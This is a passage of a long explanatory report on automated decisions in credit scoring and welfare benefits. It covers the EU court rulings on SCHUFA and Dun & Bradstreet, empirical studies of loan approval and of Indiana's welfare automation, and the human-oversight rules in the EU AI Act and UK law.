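The case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint. A court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the CJEU.

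SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA did not have to explain the applicant's score. The bank might have had to explain its decision, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either of them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU refused to read Article 22 in a way that left this gap.

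The CJEU checked three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling. The third condition concerned the effect on the applicant, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

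The ruling realistically treats a credit score as more than advice when a bank employee signs a refusal for every applicant whose score is too low. But this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out. A lender that weighs the score against other evidence, and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, could fall outside the ruling. Applicants rarely know whether their lender does this.

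The judgment still allowed credit scoring, but SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU left that court to decide. In a preliminary opinion, the appeal court in Munich (OLG München (2025)) held that the GDPR requires courts to weigh the interests in each case and does not prohibit scoring in general.

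### An explanation that a person can use

Treating a credit score as a decision is of limited use to people who cannot find out what lowered their score. An Austrian case dealt with what a scoring agency has to explain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk.

The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not meet the agency's duty to explain. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. She challenged that decision.

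An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

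For the woman with the broken car, such an explanation might read: "If you had lived at your address for three years instead of one, the bank would have approved the loan." She could then check that figure and challenge it if it was wrong. Otherwise, she would at least know that her payment record was not the problem. An expert could learn more from a formula with a dozen weights, but it would be less useful to her.

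Companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision in favour of CK, who had sought the reasons for being refused a phone contract.

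### What changed by the end of 2026

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, to help consumers follow the calculation. The score is still statistical and runs from 100 to 999 points, according to inFranken.de's *Bis zu 999 Punkte*.

mobiFlip's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found other, sometimes more complex, models still in use alongside the new score, including a separate score for mortgages. The Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it is less transparent than it claims. An applicant who has studied the 12 criteria may therefore still not know which score led to a refusal.

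Consumer advice centres collected complaints about the new score between March and May 2026. One man said he had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored 695. Others lost points after switching to a cheaper bank account or phone contract. A 22-year-old objected that the score penalised him for the short credit and housing history normal at his age. Some said they now felt they had to stay with their current providers to protect their score, which is a loss of autonomy even if no lender ever refuses them.

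vzbv selected especially striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such problems are. A lower number after the switch also doesn't prove that someone's credit standing fell, because SCHUFA says the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Complaints that SCHUFA answered specific questions only in general terms, or not at all, are harder to dismiss. One man said he could correct the recorded age of his address only by paying for an official certificate, and that SCHUFA did not tell him where the date had come from. Nobody knows how many such errors exist. The Bundesregierung said in May 2026 that it had no information on the extent of wrong entries.

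Parliament has replaced section 31 with section 37a, which has applied since November 2026. It regulates which data agencies may use to calculate a score and what they must tell people. The old law allowed them to use an address as long as it was not the only data. A draft of the new section banned address and bank account data without exception. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected that this would endanger established methods of preventing fraud.

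The same legislative package implements a new EU directive on consumer credit. It extends the rules to loans under €200 and requires lenders to check more carefully whether applicants can repay. The research institute iff (2026) thinks these changes could lead to more careful lending and better protection from excessive debt. The directive also entitles consumers to human intervention when a lender has assessed them automatically. The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

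Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with the burden of proof in October 2026. Four people had wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent them tables listing their scores and estimated probabilities of payment, with the types of data used and the default risk attached to each, as Schebitz describes in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (2026). An appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more. The Federal Court set aside the Dresden rulings, at least in part, and sent the cases back.

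According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), SCHUFA has to explain a score only if it was decisive for something with significant consequences, such as a refused contract, and the person scored has to prove that it was. But the Federal Court made this easy to prove. If SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards, a court will presume that the score was decisive. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2026) also asks whether the score played a decisive role.

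SCHUFA won the appeal, and the headline on Nicolas's article calls this a victory for the data collectors. But the presumption considerably helps people who have been refused a loan, because they cannot see how the bank used the score. The ruling is less useful to people who want to understand their score before they apply. The Federal Court also held that the 2023 tables were not enough where the right to an explanation applies, and left the Dresden court to decide how much more SCHUFA must disclose.

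### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

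This duty applies to human and automated refusals alike, so the applicant does not have to prove that a computer decided. The notice also comes from the lender, which avoids the gap that OQ faced. But the official commentary on the regulations allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining whether the period was too short or how much it mattered. The woman with the car would learn within a month that her address counted against her, but perhaps not that two more years there would have changed the result. These laws also do not entitle her to have a person reconsider the loan.

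### What happens when software approves everyone

An explanation helps people contest a refusal, but it does not show whether the loan would have benefited them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, tested this with a Nigerian lender that offers small loans through a smartphone app. Its software scores applicants using data on their phone use.

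The experiment enrolled 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved a randomly chosen half of them regardless of their credit score, unless their application raised suspicions of fraud. The other half had to pass the usual cut-off. Approved applicants also received a random limit on their first loan, from about $2.75 to $35.75. Roughly three months later, the researchers surveyed 1,618 people by phone.

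Automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, that would move the average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire. Among people whose scores would have led to a refusal, approval increased borrowing from the lender by about $30. The study found no significant effect on income, spending, resilience to shocks or women's economic empowerment, and was large enough to rule out big changes in either direction. Offering larger loans did not significantly affect well-being.

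The experiment tests the cut-off for approval, not automated against human lending, because software made the decisions in both groups. On average, people whom the lender would normally have rejected felt better when it approved them. This is consistent with a rule based on repayment that does not account for what the money is worth to the borrower. Björkegren and his co-authors suggest that a little cash may relieve distress when it is urgently needed. The effect seemed larger for unemployed people and those with low scores, but these differences were not statistically significant.

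The study's main weakness is its survey sample. The analysis includes only about 3% of the people enrolled, and they had to answer a text message to take part. Fewer people from the automatic approval group responded, and the researchers' weighting could not correct for differences in mood between people who replied and people who did not. Three months is also a short time for a debt problem to develop. The study followed new customers with small loans, so it provides little evidence about people who have borrowed from the same app for years.

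Two related studies cited by Björkegren and colleagues compared people just above and just below a credit score cut-off. In Kenya, digital loans made households somewhat better able to cope with shocks. In Malawi, there was some evidence that borrowers felt better off financially.

### Loans that leave people worse off

The Nigerian loans cost 15–22% a month. If a lender lost the entire loan on a default and had no other costs, it would break even at a default rate of 13% (15/115) at the lower interest rate and 18% (22/122) at the higher. In the sample, 7% of loans ended in default, well below both break-even rates, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. High interest therefore lets a lender stay profitable even when nearly a quarter of its customers default at some point. Defaulting had limited consequences for these borrowers, since the lender charged no late fee, but it did bar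 them from future loans.

Research on payday loans (small, expensive loans due on the next payday) is less encouraging. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2019) compared British applicants just above and below lenders' score cut-offs, using data from before Britain capped the price of such loans in 2015. Approval eased people's finances somewhat at first, but then led them to borrow more and caused a lasting increase in defaults and in breaches of overdraft limits. *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019) used the same method with an American lender and found that approving first-time applicants roughly doubled their rate of one form of bankruptcy over the next two years.

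These results are compatible with those of the Nigerian experiment. The payday studies followed borrowers for longer and measured financial trouble, while the experiment measured how people felt after about three months. Someone may well be less depressed in the month the loan arrives and more indebted a year later. Studies based on a cut-off also apply mainly to people close to it, and the loans, prices and legal consequences of default differed between countries. Fernald and colleagues' 2008 study of microfinance, also cited in the Nigerian paper, found that access to credit reduced depression but increased stress in the same people.

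Speed is the part of this that depends most directly on automation. In *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, Burlando, Kuhn and Prina studied a digital lender in Mexico and found that doubling the wait for the money from ten hours to twenty reduced the likelihood of default by 21%. A longer wait may give people time to reconsider or find the money elsewhere. But it would also delay help for someone who needs to pay a hospital today, so a waiting period suits some loans better than others.

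### Discrimination by people and by software

Whether automation makes lending fairer depends partly on what it replaces. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British lender whose employees decided on applications assigned to them largely by chance. It found that the employees were biased against immigrants and older people, in the sense that the lender would have earned more in the long run by approving more of them. The employees' performance targets rewarded short-term results. A machine learning rule designed to predict long-term profit would have removed the bias and increased profits.

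Evidence from actual automation supports the same conclusion. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Howell, Kuchler and colleagues examined the Paycheck Protection Program, under which American banks issued government-guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their lending procedures. The lenders bore no credit risk, however, so the software mostly processed applications and did not have to predict who would default. The study is good evidence that automation can remove human prejudice and make small loans worth processing, but weaker evidence about credit scores.

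*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid higher interest rates than others who posed the same credit risk. Online lenders had about the same gap as other lenders on mortgages backed by the large government-sponsored companies, and a smaller one only on some government-insured loans. The study's 2019 working paper had reported that online lenders discriminate 40% less than lenders who meet their customers. That figure is widely quoted, but the later results make it a poor guide to online lending in general.

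A more sophisticated model can also widen differences between groups even if its designers are not prejudiced. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage data to compare a traditional statistical model with machine learning. The machine-learning model predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. Most of the difference came from the model's greater flexibility in relating permitted data to risk, and less from inferring borrowers' race, so removing race from the data would not have prevented it.

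These studies measure approvals, interest rates and profits, so material security is the only dimension of well-being they address. They also leave out people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Even a consistent score is little help to a 22-year-old or a recent immigrant with a short credit record, because it counts a lack of evidence about them as a risk.

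## What controlled studies show about automation and well-being

Robodebt, MiDAS and South Africa's grant checks hurt many people, but case histories cannot show how much of the harm came from using software. The people who complain, sue or appeal are not typical, because some were hurt unusually badly and others are unusually persistent. Case histories leave out people who gave up after the first letter and people whom a computer paid correctly within two days.

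A bad rule also harms people when humans apply it, as officials did in the manual version of Robodebt and investigators did with MiDAS's logic trees.

AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief based on ethnographic research and workshops in eight European countries, reports that some people welcome digital self-service, while many, including the most disadvantaged, find it a burden. Interviews and other research of this kind help researchers decide what to measure, but they too cannot establish whether the same people would have had an easier time with a caseworker.

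### The comparison that would measure added harm

Researchers need to compare two similar groups of people under the same rule over the same period, with software deciding for one group and officials for the other. They must measure income, health or mental state in both groups, including among people who never complained. Random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar. Comparing places that get the system earlier with places that get it later is a reasonable substitute.

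The total harm from wrong decisions is roughly

H = N × r × h,

where N is the number of cases decided, r is the share decided wrongly and h is the average loss of well-being from a wrong decision. The added harm is H with software minus H with officials.

Suppose officials and software both get 10% of cases wrong, but officials review 20,000 files a year and the software handles 20,000 a week, as in Robodebt. The officials would make 2,000 mistakes a year and the software 104,000. A study would find a large difference if it compared whole regions, but none if it compared individual decisions. If the software were paying claims instead of raising debts, the extra volume could be a benefit.

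### How Indiana replaced its caseworkers

The closest thing to the regional comparison comes from Indiana, which in December 2006 awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run its welfare services. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) studied the effect on three programmes: SNAP, which helps poor households buy food; TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs for people on low incomes.

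Previously, a local caseworker met each family in person and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone. A computerised queue split their cases into separate tasks, so they spoke to a different operator each time they called. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not explain the mistake. By early 2009 the system had lost track of nearly 283,000 documents. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but lost her benefits anyway.

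Indiana automated much of the work that led up to eligibility decisions. The state still made the final decisions, so they were not fully automated in the strict sense.

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. The state then halted the expansion because the system was performing badly, so 33 of its 92 counties kept their caseworkers. Wu and Meyer used these 33 as the comparison group, except for the two most populous, which differed too much from the rest.

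Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. The comparison matters because a recession was pushing enrolment up across the state. Suppose that over a year enrolment rises from 1,000 to 1,100 in a county with caseworkers and falls from 1,000 to 935 in an automated one. The estimated effect is

(935 / 1,000) ÷ (1,100 / 1,000) − 1 = −15%.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given −6.5%.

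### How far enrolment fell

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect after one year | Average effect over three years | Effect six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | −24% | −19% | None |
| SNAP | 6–12 months | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 12 months | −4% | −3% | −2% |

Renewals explain much of the difference between programmes. New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three, but the exit rate rose most in TANF and hardly at all in Medicaid. TANF recipients also tend to be worse off, so they might have coped less well with the new system. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who received all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% in TANF, 4.2% in SNAP and almost nothing in Medicaid. Because these were the same people, differences in the programmes'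 procedures must account for most of the gap.

Several checks support the study's design. SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups of counties for 18 years before the rollout. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed no significant change. Adding border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison made little difference. The statistical weakness is that the counties switched over in just three waves. Once Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the Medicaid result was no longer statistically significant, and the other two results were significant only at the 10% level.

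A bigger problem is that the estimates combine the effects of losing caseworkers and automating the processing with those of a new contractor, jammed phone lines and missing paperwork. SNAP enrolment began to recover around the time the state made IBM agree to a plan of corrections, and the state later restored more face-to-face help. This fits the view that people suffered mainly from losing their caseworkers, but the state was trying to fix several faults at once. To separate the effect of automation from that of losing caseworkers, a state would have to introduce the software in some counties while keeping their caseworkers.

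### Who lost benefits

A burdensome procedure could screen out people with little need, if they decide the benefit isn't worth the trouble. In Indiana this happened among new applicants. People who joined SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict, and more of them had a disabled person in the household.

The opposite happened among existing recipients. The people who left SNAP in automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than expected, were more likely to live in a household with a disabled member, and had been on the programme longer. On average, those still enrolled were slightly needier than before, which could be mistaken for good targeting if nobody checked who had been dropped. Enrolment also fell more in counties with high poverty rates.

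The share of SNAP cases in which Indiana paid too much fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so the system probably kept out some ineligible people. The 15% is therefore not a rate of wrongful refusal. But the people who left the rolls were unusually poor, which would not have happened if the system had mainly removed people with too much income.

### From lost benefits to financial distress

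Enrolment is only a proxy for well-being, and Wu and Meyer left the effects on health and finances to later research. A cut in benefits usually lowers income at first, but people may respond by finding work. *The Effect of Reducing Welfare Access* (Hicks, Simard-Duplain and colleagues, 2023) linked Canadian welfare records to tax returns and found that, after welfare became harder to get, people made up enough of the loss through work to raise average income. Average income can rise while some families become much poorer, so it matters who loses the benefit. The people who left SNAP in Indiana were more often from households with a disabled member, and many may have had little chance of replacing the benefit with wages.

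The economists Tabak and Bhardwaj studied the same Indiana rollout in *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress*, using a credit agency's records on 1% of American consumers. Debts in collection, bankruptcies and property crime all rose in the automated counties. A related paper, *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime* (Bhardwaj and Tabak, 2023), also reported lower credit scores.

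This is the best evidence that the change damaged people's material security, but it is weaker than the evidence on enrolment. The rollout coincided with the start of the financial crisis, and the automated counties were poorer and depended more on manufacturing. Their residents might have fallen behind on debts faster even if they had kept their caseworkers, although Wu and Meyer found that unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties. It is also hard to separate the effects of the software from those of losing staff.

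Automation's effects on mental health are even harder to establish, because the evidence from Robodebt is mostly testimony and the Nigerian loan experiment did not compare automated decisions with human ones.

### When the agency removes a step

Procedures run by people also cost eligible households money. SNAP recipients have to renew their eligibility, often through an interview, and those with an interview late in the month have less time to reschedule if they miss it. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that a later interview date made people about 22% less likely to renew. Those who lost benefits for this reason were as needy as the average participant, and a quarter of them stayed off SNAP for more than a year. The paper estimated that they lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. An agency could have prevented these losses by renewing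 benefits automatically from its own records.

A reform of SNAP reporting in California tested part of this idea. The state had required households to report every quarter to keep their benefits. After it dropped this requirement, benefits continued by default for longer, and Unrath found that more people stayed enrolled.

Unrath judged the reform by its marginal value of public funds, which is

the value of the benefits to recipients ÷ the net cost to the government.

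The net cost includes the extra benefits paid, minus what the state saves by no longer processing the reports. A quarterly check might be worth having if it mainly removed people who earned too much. Unrath accounted for this and still concluded that the checks cost more to run than the better targeting saved, so removing them made people better off overall.

The California study supports automatic renewal only indirectly, because the state removed a form but did not let software make the decision. Fully automatic renewal would also depend on the accuracy of the agency's data. In South Africa, people could wrongly be cut off because of outdated unemployment records, and an automatic check in Indiana could have made the same mistake. If the software is only allowed to approve renewals, a bad record leads to an overpayment or leaves the person to renew in the usual way, but if the software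 is also allowed to refuse them, the person can wrongly lose benefits.

### How people judge a decision by computer

Other researchers have asked people what they think of automated decisions. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) gave people in Britain hypothetical cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion. They interviewed 19 people and ran two online experiments, with 325 and 65 participants.

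Many interviewees found the decisions impersonal. Several objected to judging one person by the behaviour of others, and one complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". Others accepted a refusal if the applicant could have done something to avoid it. Some doubted that fairness applied to a machine that follows its owners' instructions.

The experiments tested four kinds of explanation. One listed how much each fact had counted, and another told the applicant what would have had to be different to change the decision, as the EU's highest court later suggested in the case of the refused phone contract. The third described a similar past customer, and the last gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or income. When each participant saw only one kind, the kind they saw made little difference to how fair they rated the decision. When participants could compare all four for the same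 case, they rated the decision as less fair if the explanation relied on a similar customer. People who receive a single refusal letter see only one explanation, so a better style of explanation may improve their sense of fairness less than the comparison suggests.

The study measures judgements of fairness by people with nothing at stake. Every decision in it came from a computer, so it cannot show whether the same refusal from an official would have seemed fairer. It also provides little quantitative evidence about dignity. The researchers left out standard survey questions about whether people had been able to express their views, because these made little sense for an imaginary decision by a computer. The evidence on dignity therefore comes from the 19 interviews.

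### Trading speed against wrongful refusals

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in the United States and Britain to choose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide faster but wrongly reject more claims. People answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

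In the American sample of 987 people, a decision one week sooner made up for a rise of 2.4 percentage points in false rejections. In a British sample of 1,462, it made up for a rise of 5 points. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the official, the British participants still slightly preferred the official, with an average answer of 45.

These rates are easier to judge with a concrete case. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. At the American rate, 976 of them get an answer a week earlier and another 24 are wrongly refused. Counting only weeks of benefit, the two sides balance if each refusal lasts

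976 / 24 ≈ 41 weeks.

At the British rate, the figure is 950 / 50 = 19 weeks. Even this figure is too favorable to the faster system, because going without income for 19 weeks is probably far more than 19 times as bad as waiting one extra week.

Current claimants were slightly less willing than other people to accept the AI, by about six points on the scale in both countries. A third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, suggests a possible reason. Claimants cared nearly as much as others about errors but gave only about half as much weight to speed. The study does not explain why speed mattered less to them, which is surprising because waiting hurts claimants most.

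People who do not claim benefits also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept the AI, by 6 points in the United States and 4 in Britain. The researchers paid the British participants for accurate guesses. A government that relied on a general opinion poll could therefore choose a faster and less accurate system than claimants want. Telling British participants that a rejected claimant could ask a public servant for redress did not significantly change their answers.

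Stated preferences also don't measure well-being, since someone may prefer a human official and still be better off with software that pays the rent on time. Dong and colleagues also told participants how accurate the AI was, which real claimants seldom know.

None of these studies compares the health, income or mental state of people refused by software with that of similar people refused by officials under the same rule.

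| Study | Design | Outcome measured | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Meyer | Automated Indiana counties against others, before and after | Enrolment in three programmes | Fell | Combines lost caseworkers with automated processing |
| Tabak and Bhardwaj | Same rollout, with credit and crime records | Debts in collection, bankruptcies, property crime | Rose | The recession may have hit automated counties harder |
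| Homonoff and Somerville | Earlier against later interview dates | SNAP renewals | Fell with later dates | Does not test automation |
| Unrath | End of a quarterly report | Staying on SNAP; value for public money | Improved | Removed a form without automating the decision |
| Binns and colleagues | Interviews and experiments with invented refusals | Judgements of fairness | Mixed | No human decisions to compare |
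| Dong and colleagues | Choices between officials and AI, or between AI programs | Stated preferences | Claimants more averse to AI | Hypothetical choices |

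## Human review: what laws require and what reviewers do

Lawmakers require a person to oversee the software, or let people ask for a human review after a decision. They do so although nobody has yet measured whether a refusal by software does more harm than a refusal by an official. Human review works only if reviewers reverse enough wrong decisions without reversing too many right ones.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

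The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and many of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *AI Act* also gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

The Act splits the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the agency or company that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can

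- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is a short time for disputes of this kind, since Van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna ended seven months after his blood test.

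Australia's ban on changing a home care level would be hard to reconcile with the power to override, although the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires proof that overseers catch errors. A second person must confirm the result only when a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces.

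The Act also does not cover some of the simplest software. Its definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's division by 26 and South Africa's R624 test would therefore probably fall outside the Act. MiDAS's logic trees are harder to classify, because a 2026 amendment lists expert systems among the types of AI. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to fixed rules as well as to AI, but only if no human is meaningfully involved.

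### When the EU rules take effect

The oversight duties for benefits and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published nine days earlier, postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight duties for new high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
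| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

Private companies have more leeway with old systems. If a bank starts using a scoring model before December 2027, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes the model's design.

The delay arose partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for technical standards on how companies can comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore still have no official standard for what makes oversight "effective".

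The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that laws of this kind assume people can already oversee AI and offer no way to develop the ability. The paper is purely theoretical. Article 26 partly answers its objection by still requiring trained overseers for high-risk systems, but does not specify what the training should achieve.

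The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a human is involved, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee sign a loan refusal. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

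It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it starts on 2 August 2026, and the EU has not explicitly postponed that article. But the EU did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so someone refused a loan today may not be able to rely on the right until December 2027. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to be good enough to let people challenge a decision effectively.

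### Britain's change from a ban to safeguards

Until February 2026, British law had the same ban on significant automated decisions as Article 22, with the same exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps a similar ban only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, an organisation can rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal information. But it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

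Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's summary of the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender that scores applicants on their repayment records can now automate refusals more freely. An agency that uses medical records to automate decisions on disability benefits still needs either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a law or contract. Erskine-Fox notes that the new rules do not apply retroactively.

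Much now depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Act requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement are meaningful. They could require reviewers to open the file, or declare that a brief look at a ranked list is enough.

The ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. It is also working towards a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and asked companies for evidence on AI agents by 20 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

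### Green's two objections

The British safeguards apply after a decision is made, and someone has to request the human review. Green (2022) objects in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to request a review. Those who do ask may still suffer the harm while they wait.

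Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He finds that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

A restriction on "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a token human reviewer. The restriction applies to a lender that automates its refusals, but may not apply if the lender pays someone to click "confirm". Rules that require meaningful human involvement are meant to close this gap, but Green argues that none of them provides a standard for distinguishing meaningful oversight from token oversight. The documents suggest that reviewers need the authority to disagree, an understanding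 of how the algorithm works, and enough independence to weigh all the evidence. In his view, these conditions either do not improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

He cites police in London who believed a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often depart from risk scores, usually to detain people whom the tool would have released. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

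His second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Supreme courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who failed to stop it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for a supplier advertising a human in the loop without showing what difference the person makes.

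Cigna's 1.2-second reviews fit this description well. The doctor's signature supported the company's position that doctors make its refusals, but probably did nothing for the patient. The evidence from the courts applies less directly to benefits or credit, because a judge who releases someone risks a public scandal if that person commits a crime, whereas a benefits officer who approves a claim rarely faces anything comparable. The tool may also have been wrong to advise release, so an extra detention is not necessarily an error. The racial disparity among people with the same score is stronger evidence that discretion did harm.

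### What experiments show about reviewers

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid did not announce, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The first kind of error is relevant to any agency whose staff look only at cases the software flags.

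For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to look for the same bias in public decisions. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. Participants decided invented cases after reading a prediction, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information in the case conflicted with the prediction.

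Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments. This is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to computers. But the comparison doesn't show that participants gave the right weight to either source, and a reviewer who trusts software as much as a respected colleague may still miss most of its errors.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them more alert. If so, their alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

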